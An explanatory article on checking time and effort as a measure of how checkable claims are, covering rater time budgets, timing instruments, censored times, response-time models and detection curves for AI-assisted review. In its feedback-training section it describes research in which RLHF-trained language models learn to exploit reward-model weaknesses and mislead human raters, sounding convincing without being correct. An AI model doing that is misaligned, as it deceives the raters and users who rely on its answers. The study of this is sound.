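# Checking Time and Effort as a Measure of How Checkable a Claim Is

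## What checking a claim involves and why its cost is measured

A claim here is one statement, or one piece of a program's behaviour, that somebody can judge right or wrong by itself. Checking a claim means finding out whether it is right. Fact-checkers check politicians' statements, code reviewers check changes to a program, and raters check the answers AI models write. A check can take seconds or hours, and the time and effort it takes can serve as a measure of how checkable the claim is. A busy person seems less likely to judge a claim correctly when checking it takes more time and effort.

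Suppose a user asks a chatbot to summarize a forty-page inquiry report on the closure of a bridge. The summary says that the bridge opened in 1988, and that the inquiry blamed the closure mainly on neglected maintenance and only slightly on the design. A rater can check the date in under a minute by searching for the bridge's name and reading one line. The claim about the cause takes longer to check because no single line settles it. On page 9 the inspectors may list missed repairs, which seems to confirm the claim, but on page 31 they may explain that the design put the worst joints out of any repair crew's reach. Whether "mainly" is accurate depends on how they weighed everything in between. At 500 words a page, the report is 20,000 words long and takes eighty minutes to read at 250 words a minute. In three minutes the rater can read 750 words, under 4% of the report, and can say little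 more than that the summary sounds plausible.

A checker's time budget is the most time they may spend, or are willing to spend, on an item. Three minutes is a realistic budget. In *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, Alba (2023) described internal documents that gave Google's contractors deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer. Under the guidelines, contractors were to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a quick web search, and did not need to do a rigorous fact check. Google replied that some of these workers were rating tone and presentation, and that it had other ways of improving accuracy. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Communications Workers of America, reports that other employers of data workers in the United States set an average estimated time for each rating task.

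### The steps of a check

A check begins with isolating the claim, because AI answers come as running prose and someone has to decide exactly what it asserts. A date takes almost no work to isolate. The causal sentence about the bridge makes at least three claims: that the inquiry reached a finding on causes, that maintenance was among them, and that maintenance outweighed the design. This step takes careful reading and some judgment about what would count as wrong, and longer answers take more of both. Thirty claims at two minutes each take an hour. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) points out that people assess long AI outputs claim by claim but then use them whole, so a reader who has checked a few claims may come to trust all the others.

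Next the checker has to find evidence, which takes most of the time for many claims. The time and effort needed depend on where the evidence is and how much of it there is. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) illustrates this with test sets for scientific claims. Picking out the abstracts that support or refute a claim becomes much harder when the checker must search an open collection, or when the evidence covers only part of what the claim covers. A keyword search through the bridge report would help a little, but it finds only the passages that use the expected words. Work done beforehand can greatly reduce the time needed. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a competition maths problem, where anyone with the answer key can check a proposed answer at a glance. The time and effort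 a check takes therefore always depend on the kind of checker and the tools at hand as well as on the claim.

Comparing the evidence with the claim is easy when the claim is a date, but for other claims the checker can compare the wrong thing. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) distinguishes the claim an author makes, the artefact somebody runs or examines, and the resulting verdict. A verdict can be correct about the artefact without settling the claim. A programmer who tests a sorting routine on ten short lists learns that it sorts those lists, but the claim was that it sorts any list. Similarly, a rater who confirms the bridge summary against the inquiry's press release learns only that the summary matches the press release. Ruling out this kind of error takes a further check, which is tempting to skip because the checker already has a verdict.

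The last step in checking is deciding when to stop. A checker who finds a clear contradiction can stop there. When a claim is correct and its evidence is spread over forty pages, each page without a contradiction makes the claim a bit more credible, and the checker has to decide when that is enough. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, illustrates this choice with two analysts who receive the same AI draft, a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings. One reads it against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other reads only the draft, likes it and finishes in six. The first analyst spent the extra twenty-eight minutes finding and correcting the two errors, work that the second left to whoever finds them later. Lijo treats checking as a search whose detection curve shows how the chance of having found an existing error rises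 with the time spent looking.

*PA-User* (2026), a simulation of people reading a mix of human and AI text, models the same choice with a simple formula. Verifying an item takes c₀ + c₁d effort, where c₀ is fixed and d is the item's difficulty, from 0 to 1. The simulated reader has limited effort and cannot verify an item that needs more than what is left. If the reader accepts the item unverified, they notice only obvious failures. This is a reasonable rough model of a rater facing the bridge summary. Its measure of difficulty is weaker because it relies on surface features, such as how much sentence length varies, and a very plain sentence can contain a false causal claim.

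### Feedback training, reward models and gold labels

Raters' verdicts matter beyond the answers they rate, because AI companies train models on them. Feedback training means training a model to produce outputs that human raters, or a model imitating them, score highly. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025) describes the standard method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a language model that only continues text and tune it on examples until it answers questions. They then collect human judgments, typically by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. They use these judgments to train a reward model, usually a version of the same language model adapted to return a single number that predicts how much people would like a given answer. Finally, the language model writes many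 answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Developers use a reward model because people are too slow and too expensive to score every answer the process generates. Lambert calls its score a proxy at best. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) show in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that developers want correctness but can only collect ratings from individual people working under time limits, and that training then optimises a cheaper automatic stand-in for those ratings. If raters who skim tend to approve a confident causal summary, a reward model trained on their ratings can pick up the same tendency, and the language model then earns a high score for sounding confident about the bridge whether or not it has the cause right.

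RLHF is now only one part of how developers finish a model. Lambert describes a newer method used alongside it, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits domains such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. Developers still use human raters. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to rate and critique ChatGPT's replies, and that Anthropic confirmed it also uses human review. According to the International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*, a reviewer summarises what the user was trying to do and then scores several versions of the reply from one to seven. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* adds that these reviewers flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise grade factual accuracy. Finding an error that takes an hour to detect is therefore outside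 their job, though other teams may well grade accuracy.

Researchers measure how often raters go wrong by comparing their verdicts with gold labels, which are verdicts that everyone agrees to treat as true. A gold label can come from experts without a time limit, a full suite of tests, or an answer known beforehand. For questions about long passages, Wen and colleagues took gold labels from three to five people who read without a time limit, and for programs, they used test suites averaging 34 tests per problem. Gold labels can still be wrong, but they take far more work than ordinary ratings, so they are scarce.

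A missed error is a wrong claim or output that the checker accepts as correct, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong ones that checkers accept. If 40 of 100 claims are wrong by the gold labels and raters accept 10 of those 40, the false positive rate is 25%. How raters treat the 60 correct claims does not affect this rate. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) explains that if a model is right on 90% of questions, a rater who accepts every answer unread is also right 90% of the time. That rater's false positive rate is 100% because they accept every wrong answer.

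### Checkability and checking cost

Checkability is how reliably a given kind of checker, with given tools, can tell whether a claim is right. It is a probability. If 97 of 100 raters with a search engine judge claims like the bridge's opening date correctly, the checkability of such claims, for such raters, is about 0.97. The sample has to include wrong dates as well as right ones, or the rater who accepts everything will look perfect. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, treat the ability to verify an AI's recommendation as a matter of degree that depends on the person, the task and whatever explanation comes with the answer. Their clearest case is a maze. Told only that a way through exists, a person has to solve the maze to check. Given a path drawn on it, the person just follows the line. (If the line runs through a wall, that path is wrong, but another may still exist,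 so the cheap check settles the question in one direction only.)

Checking time and effort are the amounts of each that a given kind of checker needs to reach a set accuracy on a claim, such as half a minute with a search engine or eighty minutes with a report. Claims that take longer to check are often also judged less accurately, since a hurried person has more chances to get them wrong. But Wei lists "fast to verify" and "low noise" as separate properties of a task, and a task can have one without the other. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers is slow, but a patient person will get it right. Deciding whether a hotel review is fake takes a minute, and spending another hour on the same text would improve most readers' accuracy very little.

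Checking time and effort are useful proxies for checkability because researchers can record them without knowing the right answer. Measuring how often raters judge a claim correctly requires a gold label, and gold labels are hardest to get for long or specialised claims, where a measure of checkability would be most useful. But the measure is defined as the time and effort needed "to reach a set accuracy", and researchers do need gold labels to confirm that checkers reached it. In practice, they would confirm it on a sample and rely on recorded time for the rest. Recorded times can also be incomplete. For example, when a time limit ends a check, researchers know only that the check needed longer than the limit.

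### The argument in three links

If checking cost is to say anything about AI models trained on human ratings, three things have to hold.

1. Under a time budget, checkers miss errors more often in claims that are costly to check.
2. Feedback training removes the errors that raters notice and leaves the others.
3. Checking cost, measured in advance, therefore predicts where the missed errors lie in the trained model's outputs.

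In a hypothetical example, a model's answers contain ten wrong dates and ten wrong causal summaries. Raters with three minutes each notice nine of the dates and two of the summaries. If training removed exactly the errors they noticed, one wrong date and eight wrong summaries would remain. The model would be more accurate, but nearly all of its remaining errors would be of the kind these raters miss.

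The link about time budgets is the easiest to test because it needs no AI model, only checkers, a clock and claims with gold labels. The link may still not hold, because raters may also skip quick checks when they think the point is trivial. The Google guidelines that Alba described included an answer that dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983, when it came out in 1988, and told raters that this was a minor fact in context. One lookup would have caught the error. An error like that survives because nobody thinks it is worth half a minute, so the time and effort needed to check it don't predict whether it survives.

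The link about training can fail in more ways. Training shifts a model's general tendencies rather than removing errors one at a time, so a model that learns to be careful with dates might also become more careful with causes. The opposite could also happen. Wen and colleagues hypothesize that a model under this kind of training learns to exploit weaknesses its reward model inherited from human raters, and so gets better at convincing people without getting better at the task. Errors that take a lot of time and effort to check would then become more common, rather than just persisting.

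The prediction in the last link depends on the other two links and could fail even if both hold. A model might, from the start, make so few errors in hard-to-check claims that most missed errors are in easy ones. Training might also change how much time and effort checking takes, for instance by making wrong answers read more smoothly, so that times recorded on older outputs no longer apply. To test the prediction directly, a researcher would have to time how long people take to check individual claims from before and after feedback training, with gold labels for both sets. No known study has done this, so the evidence for the whole argument is indirect. It comes from separate research on fact-checkers, code reviewers and raters, most of which bears on only one link.

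## How checking time and effort are measured

The third link of the argument is predicting missed errors from checking time and effort. To do this, researchers have to measure time and effort before they know where the errors are. These measurements do not test any of the links, but poor ones can hide a real relationship with missed errors, or make one appear where none exists.

### Timers, logs and other instruments

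The most common instrument is a timer in the software that displays the item. *Test item response time and the response likelihood* (2009) defines response time in computer-based tests as the time from when a question appears on the screen to when it is answered. Crowdsourcing researchers, who study small paid online tasks, use a similar method. *Understanding Workers, Developing Effective Tasks, and Enhancing Marketplace Dynamics* (2017) takes the start and end time of each task and uses the median difference as its measure of effort. The difference includes any interruptions, such as a phone call. If some raters guess after four seconds and others spend ninety seconds looking the claim up, the average also fails to describe either group.

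Interface logs give more detail because they record each action. Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Code Review*, tracked when Google's reviewers opened a change, viewed the edited lines, commented or approved. They grouped a reviewer's actions on one change into a session if consecutive actions were no more than ten minutes apart. By this count, developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing, with a median of 2.6. The ten-minute cutoff is a guess about whether a reviewer is still working between actions, so the total can leave out twelve minutes of silent reading and include a nine-minute coffee break.

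Meta records how long reviewers look at a change in its review tool, a measure it calls "Eyeball Time" (Meta, 2022). It uses this to detect rubber-stamping, where reviewers approve changes they have hardly read. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) reports that the SmartBear review tool has recorded viewing time for the same purpose since 2006. A ten-second view of a large change is good evidence that nobody checked it, but a long view is weaker evidence that somebody did, because the page may have been open but unread.

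Researchers can also count steps, such as the searches a fact-checker runs or the tests a programmer writes. Breaks and slow reading do not affect these counts. Counting steps also suits AI reviewers, whose speed depends partly on hardware, and at least one experiment has counted their lookups. But steps differ in how much work they take. Confirming the bridge's opening date and opening the forty-page inquiry report each count as one lookup, though the report takes much longer to read.

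An eye tracker uses a camera to estimate where a person is looking, many times a second. For the bridge report, it could show whether a rater reached page 31 and then went back to page 9. It cannot show whether the rater understood either page, and it misses any thinking done while looking away from the report. The equipment also makes large studies difficult.

Asking people is much easier. The NASA Task Load Index is a questionnaire on which people rate a task's mental demand, time pressure and frustration. It can pick up strain that a timer misses, since two minutes comparing contract clauses are harder than two minutes waiting for a page to load. But Cheng, Teevan and Bernstein (2015), in *Measuring Crowdsourcing Effort with Error-Time Curves*, tried it on ten kinds of small task and found that it could not distinguish well between the easy ones. People also misjudge their own times. Workers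 who looked for a spelling error in a sentence thought they took 8 seconds but took 10.9. People can also overestimate. Sadowski and colleagues contrast the 3.2 hours a week logged at Google with the 6.4 that open-source developers reported in an earlier survey, and read the gap as a sign that Google's process is light. Some of the gap may come from comparing a log with people's memories.

The remaining two instruments don't require a human to carry out the check. One is rated effort, in which someone reads the item and estimates how much work it would take to check. This is fast enough to use on thousands of items, but Cheng and colleagues cite earlier research in which experts underestimated how long tasks take novices.

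The other measure is the bill for an automated checker. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a fact-checking agent, a language model that searches the web by itself, on articles containing misinformation. They estimate that it cost an average of 17.86 cents per article, with 11.46 cents for searches and 6.40 cents for the model's reading and writing. Such bills are easy to collect, but they depend on prices. If searches cost half as much, checking the same article would cost about 12 cents. The bill also stops growing when the agent gives up, so it can be low even for a claim that is impossible to check.

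### Working time and delay

Only working time counts towards checking effort. Suppose a programmer submits a change at ten in the morning. The reviewer is in meetings until two, then reads the change for twelve minutes and approves it. The approval took four hours and twelve minutes to arrive, but only the twelve minutes of reading count. Likewise, a fact-check of a Monday speech that appears on Thursday may contain an hour of work, with the rest of the time spent waiting for an editor or for a ministry to answer an email.

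Many published figures on code review are delays. Kudrjavets and Rastogi (2023), in *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?*, asked developers about three of them: the time to first response, to acceptance, and to merging, when the change joins the main code. All three include time the change spends waiting for someone to look at it. Even a measure called "review time" can include waiting. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022) describes a scheme in which review time runs from when a change is ready for reviewers until they reach a decision, including any time they leave it untouched.

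Delays also depend heavily on custom. Kudrjavets and Rastogi found that companies usually expect a response within 24 hours, while the Linux project warns contributors that they may wait more than a week at busy times. This difference is very weak evidence of how hard the code is to check.

At Google, the median time for the whole review process was under four hours. The median reviewer handled 4 changes a week and spent 2.6 hours reviewing them, or roughly 39 minutes per change, though this figure is imprecise because it divides one median by another. *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025) uses separate survey questions for time spent reviewing and time spent waiting for a response. In its survey, 84% of respondents spent up to five hours a week reviewing, and some waited four to seven days for a first response.

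An experiment at Meta shows that delays can shrink even when the work of checking stays the same. Programmers there often send a change to a whole team, and Rigby and colleagues suspected that each member was leaving the review to the others. For a random share of the programmers who did this, they had the software pick one team member to review the change. Time in review fell by 11.6% because somebody started sooner, and the researchers found no sign that reviewers rushed.

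Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, report that changes handled by an automated system had a 35% lower median "diff review wall time" than changes reviewed by people. They note that this measure includes time spent waiting in a queue, so the result does not mean that the system saved 35% of the reviewers' work.

### Cut-off times

Time limits cause a different problem. Suppose a rater has 180 seconds to check each of six claims. Three checks end with a verdict, after 40, 70 and 110 seconds, and the other three run into the limit. The log records 180 seconds for each of those three, although they needed longer by an unknown amount. Statisticians call such times censored.

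The mean of the six numbers is 127 seconds. If the unfinished checks would have taken 240, 400 and 900 seconds, the true mean is 293 seconds, more than twice as much. Leaving out the unfinished checks makes the error worse, lowering the mean to 73 seconds, because it removes the claims that take the longest to check. The true mean can't be calculated from the log alone.

A median is less affected by unfinished checks because it depends only on the middle of the list. With six checks, it is the average of the third and fourth times. The third is 110 seconds and the fourth is more than 180, so the median is more than 145 seconds. If the limit had been 300 seconds, the fourth check would have finished at 240 and the median would be exactly 175 seconds, however long the longest check took.

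A survival curve uses all the data to show the share of checks still unfinished at each moment. Here it starts at 100%, drops to 83% at 40 seconds, to 67% at 70 seconds and to 50% at 110 seconds, then stays flat until the data end at 180. The curve shows that half the checks needed more than three minutes and that there are no data beyond that point. The area under the curve up to 180 seconds is 127 seconds, the same as the misleading mean. This correctly measures the average time the rater spent per claim under the limit, which is useful for calculating pay but not for measuring how much time the claims take to check.

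Survival curves can also handle checks that end early for other reasons. Suppose that in another set of six, two checks finish at 40 and 70 seconds, a browser crash ends one at 90, one finishes at 110, and two reach the limit. After 70 seconds, four of the six are unfinished. The crash leaves three, one of which finishes at 110 seconds, so the estimated share unfinished after 110 seconds is 4/6 × 2/3, or 44%. This is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, and it assumes that the crash had nothing to do with how long the check would have taken. If the rater gave up because the claim looked hard, the curve would make the claims look quicker to check than they are.

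A verdict given just before the time limit is also hard to interpret. The raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment largely used up their three minutes, and it is impossible to tell from the time alone whether a verdict at 175 seconds was a finished check or a last-second guess.

### Separating slow people from costly claims

If one rater needs 45 seconds for a claim and another needs 160 seconds for a different claim, either the second claim is costlier or the second rater is slower. Researchers on educational testing have the same problem with students and questions. *A New Fit Assessment Framework for Common Factor Models Using Generalized Residuals* (2024) describes a model by the psychometrician Wim van der Linden as one of the most widely used for such data. For claims and raters, it is:

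log T = β(claim) − τ(person) + noise

T is the time a person spends on a claim, and log is the natural logarithm. β is the claim's time intensity, the log of the time a person of average speed takes on it. τ is the person's speed, which is subtracted because faster people take less time. The noise covers everything else, such as a lucky first search, and is normally distributed with a mean of zero. *Modelling and Using Response Times in Online Courses* (2018) traces the use of log times back to at least 1983 and this form to a 2006 paper by van der Linden.

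The model uses logarithms partly because working times are usually lopsided, with many short ones and a few very long ones, and their logs are closer to a bell curve. Logs also turn multiplication into addition, so the model describes a slow person as taking, say, 1.5 times as long over everything, which is more plausible than a fixed 30 seconds longer. Adding 1 to every β and every τ would leave the predicted times unchanged, so a convention is needed to fix their values. *A Multidimensional Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Ability* (2018) sets the average speed to zero.

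Here are invented times, without noise, for two raters who each check two claims about the bridge:

| | Opening date | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 20 seconds | 160 seconds |
| Rater B | 45 seconds | 360 seconds |

With the average speed set to zero, each claim's β is the mean of its two log times. This is (2.996 + 3.807) / 2 = 3.40 for the date and (5.075 + 5.886) / 2 = 5.48 for the cause, which convert back to 30 and 240 seconds. Rater A takes two thirds as long, which gives τ = 0.41, and rater B takes one and a half times as long, which gives τ = −0.41. The claim about the cause therefore takes either rater eight times as long to check as the date. *Does it matter if you answer slowly?* (2010) explains that a β converted into seconds is easy to interpret because it is close to the median time for the item.

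Now suppose that the log contains only rater A's time for the cause, 160 seconds, and rater B's time for the date, 45 seconds. By the raw times, the cause takes 3.6 times as long to check. The model can correct for the difference in the raters' speeds if both have also checked some other claims in common. If they have no claims in common, even indirectly through other raters, the model can't separate the effect of a slow rater from that of a claim that takes longer to check. A study that gives all the hard claims to its experts and all the easy ones to its novices has this flaw.

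The basic model also assumes that each person works at a constant speed, but a rater's speed may change near the end of a shift. *A Latent Variable Model for Response Times with Individual-Specific Change-Points* (2026) extends the model by letting each person's response times change after some item, whose position is estimated from the data. A single speed per person can also be too simple, since someone may check dates quickly and program code slowly.

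### Time at a fixed accuracy

A high τ can reflect either skill or carelessness. *Analysis of Log Data from an International Online Educational Assessment System* (2024) found that test takers who answered correctly tended to move faster from one action to the next. In crowdsourcing, *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015) confirmed an earlier finding that workers who finish very fast or very slowly are typically less accurate. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, notes that researchers often combine a model of response times with a model of correct answers and allow speed and ability to correlate.

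The definition of checking time and effort includes a set accuracy because two claims can take the same time to judge without being equally easy to check. Suppose raters spend an average of one minute on each of two claims, and judge the first correctly 95% of the time and the second 60%. The second claim is harder to check, because raters would need more than a minute to reach 95% accuracy on it, if they could reach it at all.

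Cheng and colleagues directly measured how long tasks take at a fixed accuracy. They gave workers small tasks with known answers under several time limits, in random order, and disabled the answer box when time ran out. They then fitted a curve to the error rate at each limit. On one task, workers had a 95% chance of failing when they had one second and a 10% chance when they had about 2.5 seconds. They defined Time@10 as the time limit at which the curve reaches a 10% error rate, or 90% accuracy. For finding a spelling error, it was 5.5 seconds, about half the 10.9 seconds workers took without a limit. Times recorded without a limit therefore partly measure how careful people choose to be.

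The method is cheap for short tasks. Cheng and colleagues recommend at least seven time limits and ten workers, which they estimate costs under $5 in total for a task that pays two cents. But seventy checks of the claim about the bridge's closure, with an average limit of forty minutes, would take about 47 hours. Each rater could check the claim only once, since they would remember the report, so researchers would have to use different raters for each limit or pool similar claims.

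Raters never reach the chosen accuracy on some claims. If they still misjudge 30% of hotel reviews after an hour, there is no Time@10. Cheng and colleagues also calculate the area under the whole curve, but they warn that it can be small for a task that stays hard at every time limit, because it measures how much raters improve with time. A low value could therefore mean that a claim is very easy or almost impossible to check. Raters also have to reach the chosen accuracy on wrong claims alone, because otherwise a rater could reach it by accepting every claim without reading it.

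### Dividing the time for a whole answer

Raters usually judge whole answers, so a log may record that an answer took ten minutes to check but not how long each of its five claims took. Dividing the time equally gives two minutes per claim, even if four of them took fifteen seconds each and the fifth took nine minutes.

A finer log helps only partly, because the same work can help check several claims. Suppose two claims in the bridge summary both depend on a chapter that takes six minutes to read, and each then needs one more minute of thought. Two raters who check one claim each take seven minutes apiece, while one rater who checks both takes eight minutes. The time recorded for each claim is seven minutes if researchers time it alone, four if they split the one rater's total equally, and one if they count only the time added by whichever claim is checked second. Timing a claim alone is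 the easiest method to reproduce, but it overstates how long a rater spends on that claim when checking a full answer.

The fact-checking agent in VEX-Bench is instructed to extract 10 to 20 claims from each article, but at 2.5 cents per search, its average search bill covers fewer than five searches. Either the agent used many of its searches to check several claims each, or it ran no search for some claims.

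Stopping early distorts the split in another way. A rater who finds a wrong date in the first line may reject the whole answer and never look at the claim about the cause. The log then contains no time for that claim, and treating this as a measured time of zero would make it seem the quickest claim in the answer to check. Treating it as a cut-off time of zero seconds is better because that leaves open how long the claim takes to check.

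### VEX-Bench and rated cost

VEX-Bench is a large recent example of using ratings to measure checking effort. Huang and colleagues had seven language models write misleading articles on 60 topics, using seven prompting methods, either from scratch or by distorting a real article. Each article is scored from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, including checkability and verification cost. The checkability score measures how far an article consists of specific statements that evidence could prove false, from 1 for pure opinion to 5 for densely packed factual assertions. This is a narrower meaning of checkability than how reliably a checker can judge a claim.

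The scale for verification cost runs as follows:

1. Someone could debunk the article in under a minute.
2. A few public sources are enough to check it.
3. Checking takes hours of research or specialist reading.
4. Checking takes an expert's advice or restricted data.
5. Several claims each need an expert, and some may be impossible to verify.

The scale starts with time, then moves to access and the number of claims. An article scores 4 if one phone call to an expert would settle it, and it scores higher than an article that takes an afternoon in a library to check.

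Two of the researchers independently scored 100 articles from the text alone, then discussed their disagreements and agreed on reference scores. They did no checking and recorded no times, so a score of 3 means that a reader expected checking to take hours. Huang and colleagues adjusted GPT-5.2's instructions on 50 of these articles and tested them on the other 50, then used the model to score the full set.

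The study measured agreement between scorers with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random scoring, and large disagreements count for more than small ones. By convention, values of 0.8 or more are reliable and values between 0.667 and 0.8 are tentative. GPT-5.2's agreement with the human scorers was at least 0.667 on every dimension, and was highest on how credible an article's sources look. Two other models agreed somewhat less well. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to underrate the time and effort needed to check policy and scientific articles that require a specialist, and Gemini 3.1 tended to assume that traceable public sources made an article easy to check. These results measure agreement about how much time and effort a check appears to need, so two scorers can agree and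 both be wrong about how many hours it would take.

Scoring checkability separately from checking time and effort is useful. On a scale from 0 to 100, invented articles from PAP, a persuasion-based prompting method, averaged 99 for checkability and 79 for checking time and effort. Those from MisinfoQA, which asks for an encyclopedic style, averaged 96 and 48. Both methods produce articles full of specific claims, but the PAP articles appear to take much more time and effort to check.

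Huang and colleagues compared the rated effort of checking claims with the results of their fact-checking agent. When they averaged the scores by model and prompting method, higher rated effort went with a larger share of claims for which the agent found insufficient evidence. This is encouraging, because GPT-5.2 had rated the articles without looking anything up. However, the pattern partly follows from the scale, since the top scores are for claims that need experts or restricted data, and the agent could only search the public web. The averages also do not show whether the ratings can identify which claims within a single article take more effort to check. The result is weak evidence for the first link, that checkers miss more errors in claims that take more effort to check, because the agent reported insufficient evidence where a hurried rater might accept a wrong claim.

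Rated cost also differed from what the agent spent. PAP articles had the highest average cost rating in both the invented and the rewritten sets, but checking them cost 17.40 cents each, slightly below the overall average. Articles from a method called ISC were the most expensive to check, at 23 cents, but had much lower cost ratings. Perhaps the agent stopped checking the PAP articles sooner, or the ISC articles contained more claims it could look up.

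## How the chance of catching an error grows with time

The first link of the argument, that checkers with a time budget miss more errors in claims that take more time and effort to check, depends on the shape of the detection curve. The simplest such curve comes from search theory, which Richardson (1986), in *Search Theory*, traces to the work of B. O. Koopman and his colleagues on antisubmarine warfare during the Second World War. Lijo takes a formula from Koopman's 1946 report *Search and Screening* and applies it to people checking AI drafts.

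### The exponential curve

Suppose a checker works at a steady pace on a wrong claim and never gets a better idea of where the error is. The chance of finding it in the next minute is then always the same, as long as it is still hidden. If that chance is 10%, then 90% of such errors are still hidden after one minute, 81% after two and 73% after three. Replacing minutes with ever shorter intervals turns these steps into a smooth curve:

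s(V) = 1 − exp(−V/κ)

V is the time spent looking, s(V) is the chance of having found the error by then, and κ is the mean finding time, the average time it takes to find an error that is present. After κ minutes the checker has found 63% of errors, and after 2κ minutes 86%. For a budget of three minutes, like the one Google's contractors had, the curve gives:

| Mean finding time (κ) | Errors missed after three minutes | Time needed to find 90% |
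|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 5% | 2.3 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 37% | 6.9 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 74% | 23 minutes |

The last column is always 2.3 times κ, so κ measures how much checking a claim needs to reach a fixed accuracy, and claims with a higher κ have more missed errors for any given amount of checking. The first link therefore holds automatically if the curve is right. Data on code reviewers' reading speed and experiments with imposed time limits are better evidence of whether the curve is right for people.

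The curve also implies that finding no error in a short check can be weak evidence that a claim is correct. Suppose 30% of a model's dates and 30% of its causal summaries are wrong, with a κ of one minute for dates and ten for summaries. If a rater checks one of each for three minutes and finds nothing wrong, the chance that the date is wrong falls from 30% to 2%, while the chance that the summary is wrong falls only to 24%.

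Researchers can also estimate κ even when some searches hit the time limit. Suppose six checkers each look for a seeded error. Three find it after 40, 70 and 110 seconds, and the other three are still looking when time runs out at 180. Together they spent 760 seconds and found the error three times, so the estimate of κ is 760/3, or 253 seconds. On a curve with this κ, 49% of errors are still hidden at 180 seconds, close to the half that the checkers missed. With only six checkers, many other curves would fit about as well.

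### When the checker decides when to stop

Many checkers have no fixed deadline and have to decide for themselves how long to look. Lijo, an independent researcher, models this choice for a worker who receives a draft from an AI. The draft contains an error with probability q. If the worker finds it, repairing it takes R minutes. If the worker misses it, it costs somebody c minutes later on, where c is larger than R. The expected total is:

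V + q × [s(V) × R + (1 − s(V)) × c]

Another minute of checking always costs one minute. It saves c − R minutes if it turns up the error, and the chance of that is about q × exp(−V/κ)/κ, which shrinks as the search goes on. The worker should stop when the expected saving falls to one minute, which happens at

V* = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and q† is a threshold. If the AI's error rate is below q†, even the first minute of checking isn't worth the time, so the worker shouldn't check at all.

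In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 and a missed error costs 600, or ten hours. The threshold is 5/590, about 0.85%. The formulas then give these results:

| AI's error rate (q) | Best checking time | Drafts with a missed error | Share of wrong drafts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% | 100% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% | 85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% | 8.5% |
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% | 2.8% |

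Above the threshold, the share of drafts that go out with an error doesn't depend on how good the AI is. A better AI saves the worker time, but the worker cancels the gain in quality by checking less. The false positive rate, shown in the last column, rises as the AI improves. Two kinds of claim with the same κ can therefore have very different false positive rates if checkers expect errors in only one of them.

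The time a claim takes to check still matters when workers choose when to stop, because q† is proportional to κ. With the same costs and an error rate of 10%, a worker who stops at the best moment misses 1.7% of errors when κ is one minute and 17% when κ is ten minutes. The gap closes only if missed errors in the slower-to-check claims also do about ten times as much damage. People tend to check important claims more carefully, so a study that compares quick-to-check and slow-to-check claims has to use claims of similar importance, or it may find no relationship where there is one.

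A paid rater has much less to lose than the worker in this example, because somebody else suffers from the missed error. Suppose a rater expects to lose ten minutes' pay for each missed error, has nothing to repair, and knows that 20% of claims are wrong. For claims with a κ of one minute, the threshold is 10%, so the rater checks for about 42 seconds and misses half the errors. For claims with a κ of three minutes, the threshold is 30%, so the rater doesn't check at all. When the stakes are low, the model predicts some checking of claims with the lowest κ and none of claims above a certain κ.

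### Over-trust

The calculations so far assume that the worker knows the AI's true error rate. Lijo also considers a worker who believes it is m times lower. In the example where a missed error loses ten hours, suppose the true rate is 30% but the worker believes it is 3%. The worker then checks for 6.3 minutes rather than 17.8 and misses errors in 8.5% of drafts rather than 0.85%. Measured time on checking and repairs falls by about 12 minutes per draft, but the additional missed errors lose about 46 minutes per draft, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes.

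Lijo's general formula for this loss is κ(m − 1 − ln m), which applies as long as the worker still does some checking. In the same example, the loss from overestimating the error rate tenfold is only 7 minutes. Lijo also proves that, for any detection curve, a worker who believes the error rate is lower checks for the same time or less and misses as many errors or more.

The loss is proportional to κ, so the same misplaced trust causes a larger loss for claims that take more time and effort to check. If feedback training makes answers sound more reliable than they are, raters may check them less, and the model predicts that the number of missed errors would then rise fastest where κ is high. This prediction depends on raters' beliefs, and the model does not show that training changes those beliefs.

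### An experiment on AI reviewers

Lijo tested parts of the model on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked one-page briefs that gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, nine figures in all. Some briefs contained one seeded error, such as swapped digits or a figure from another company. The reviewer had a tool that showed one line of a company's financial statement at a time, and nine lookups covered every line. Lijo measured effort by the number of lookups.

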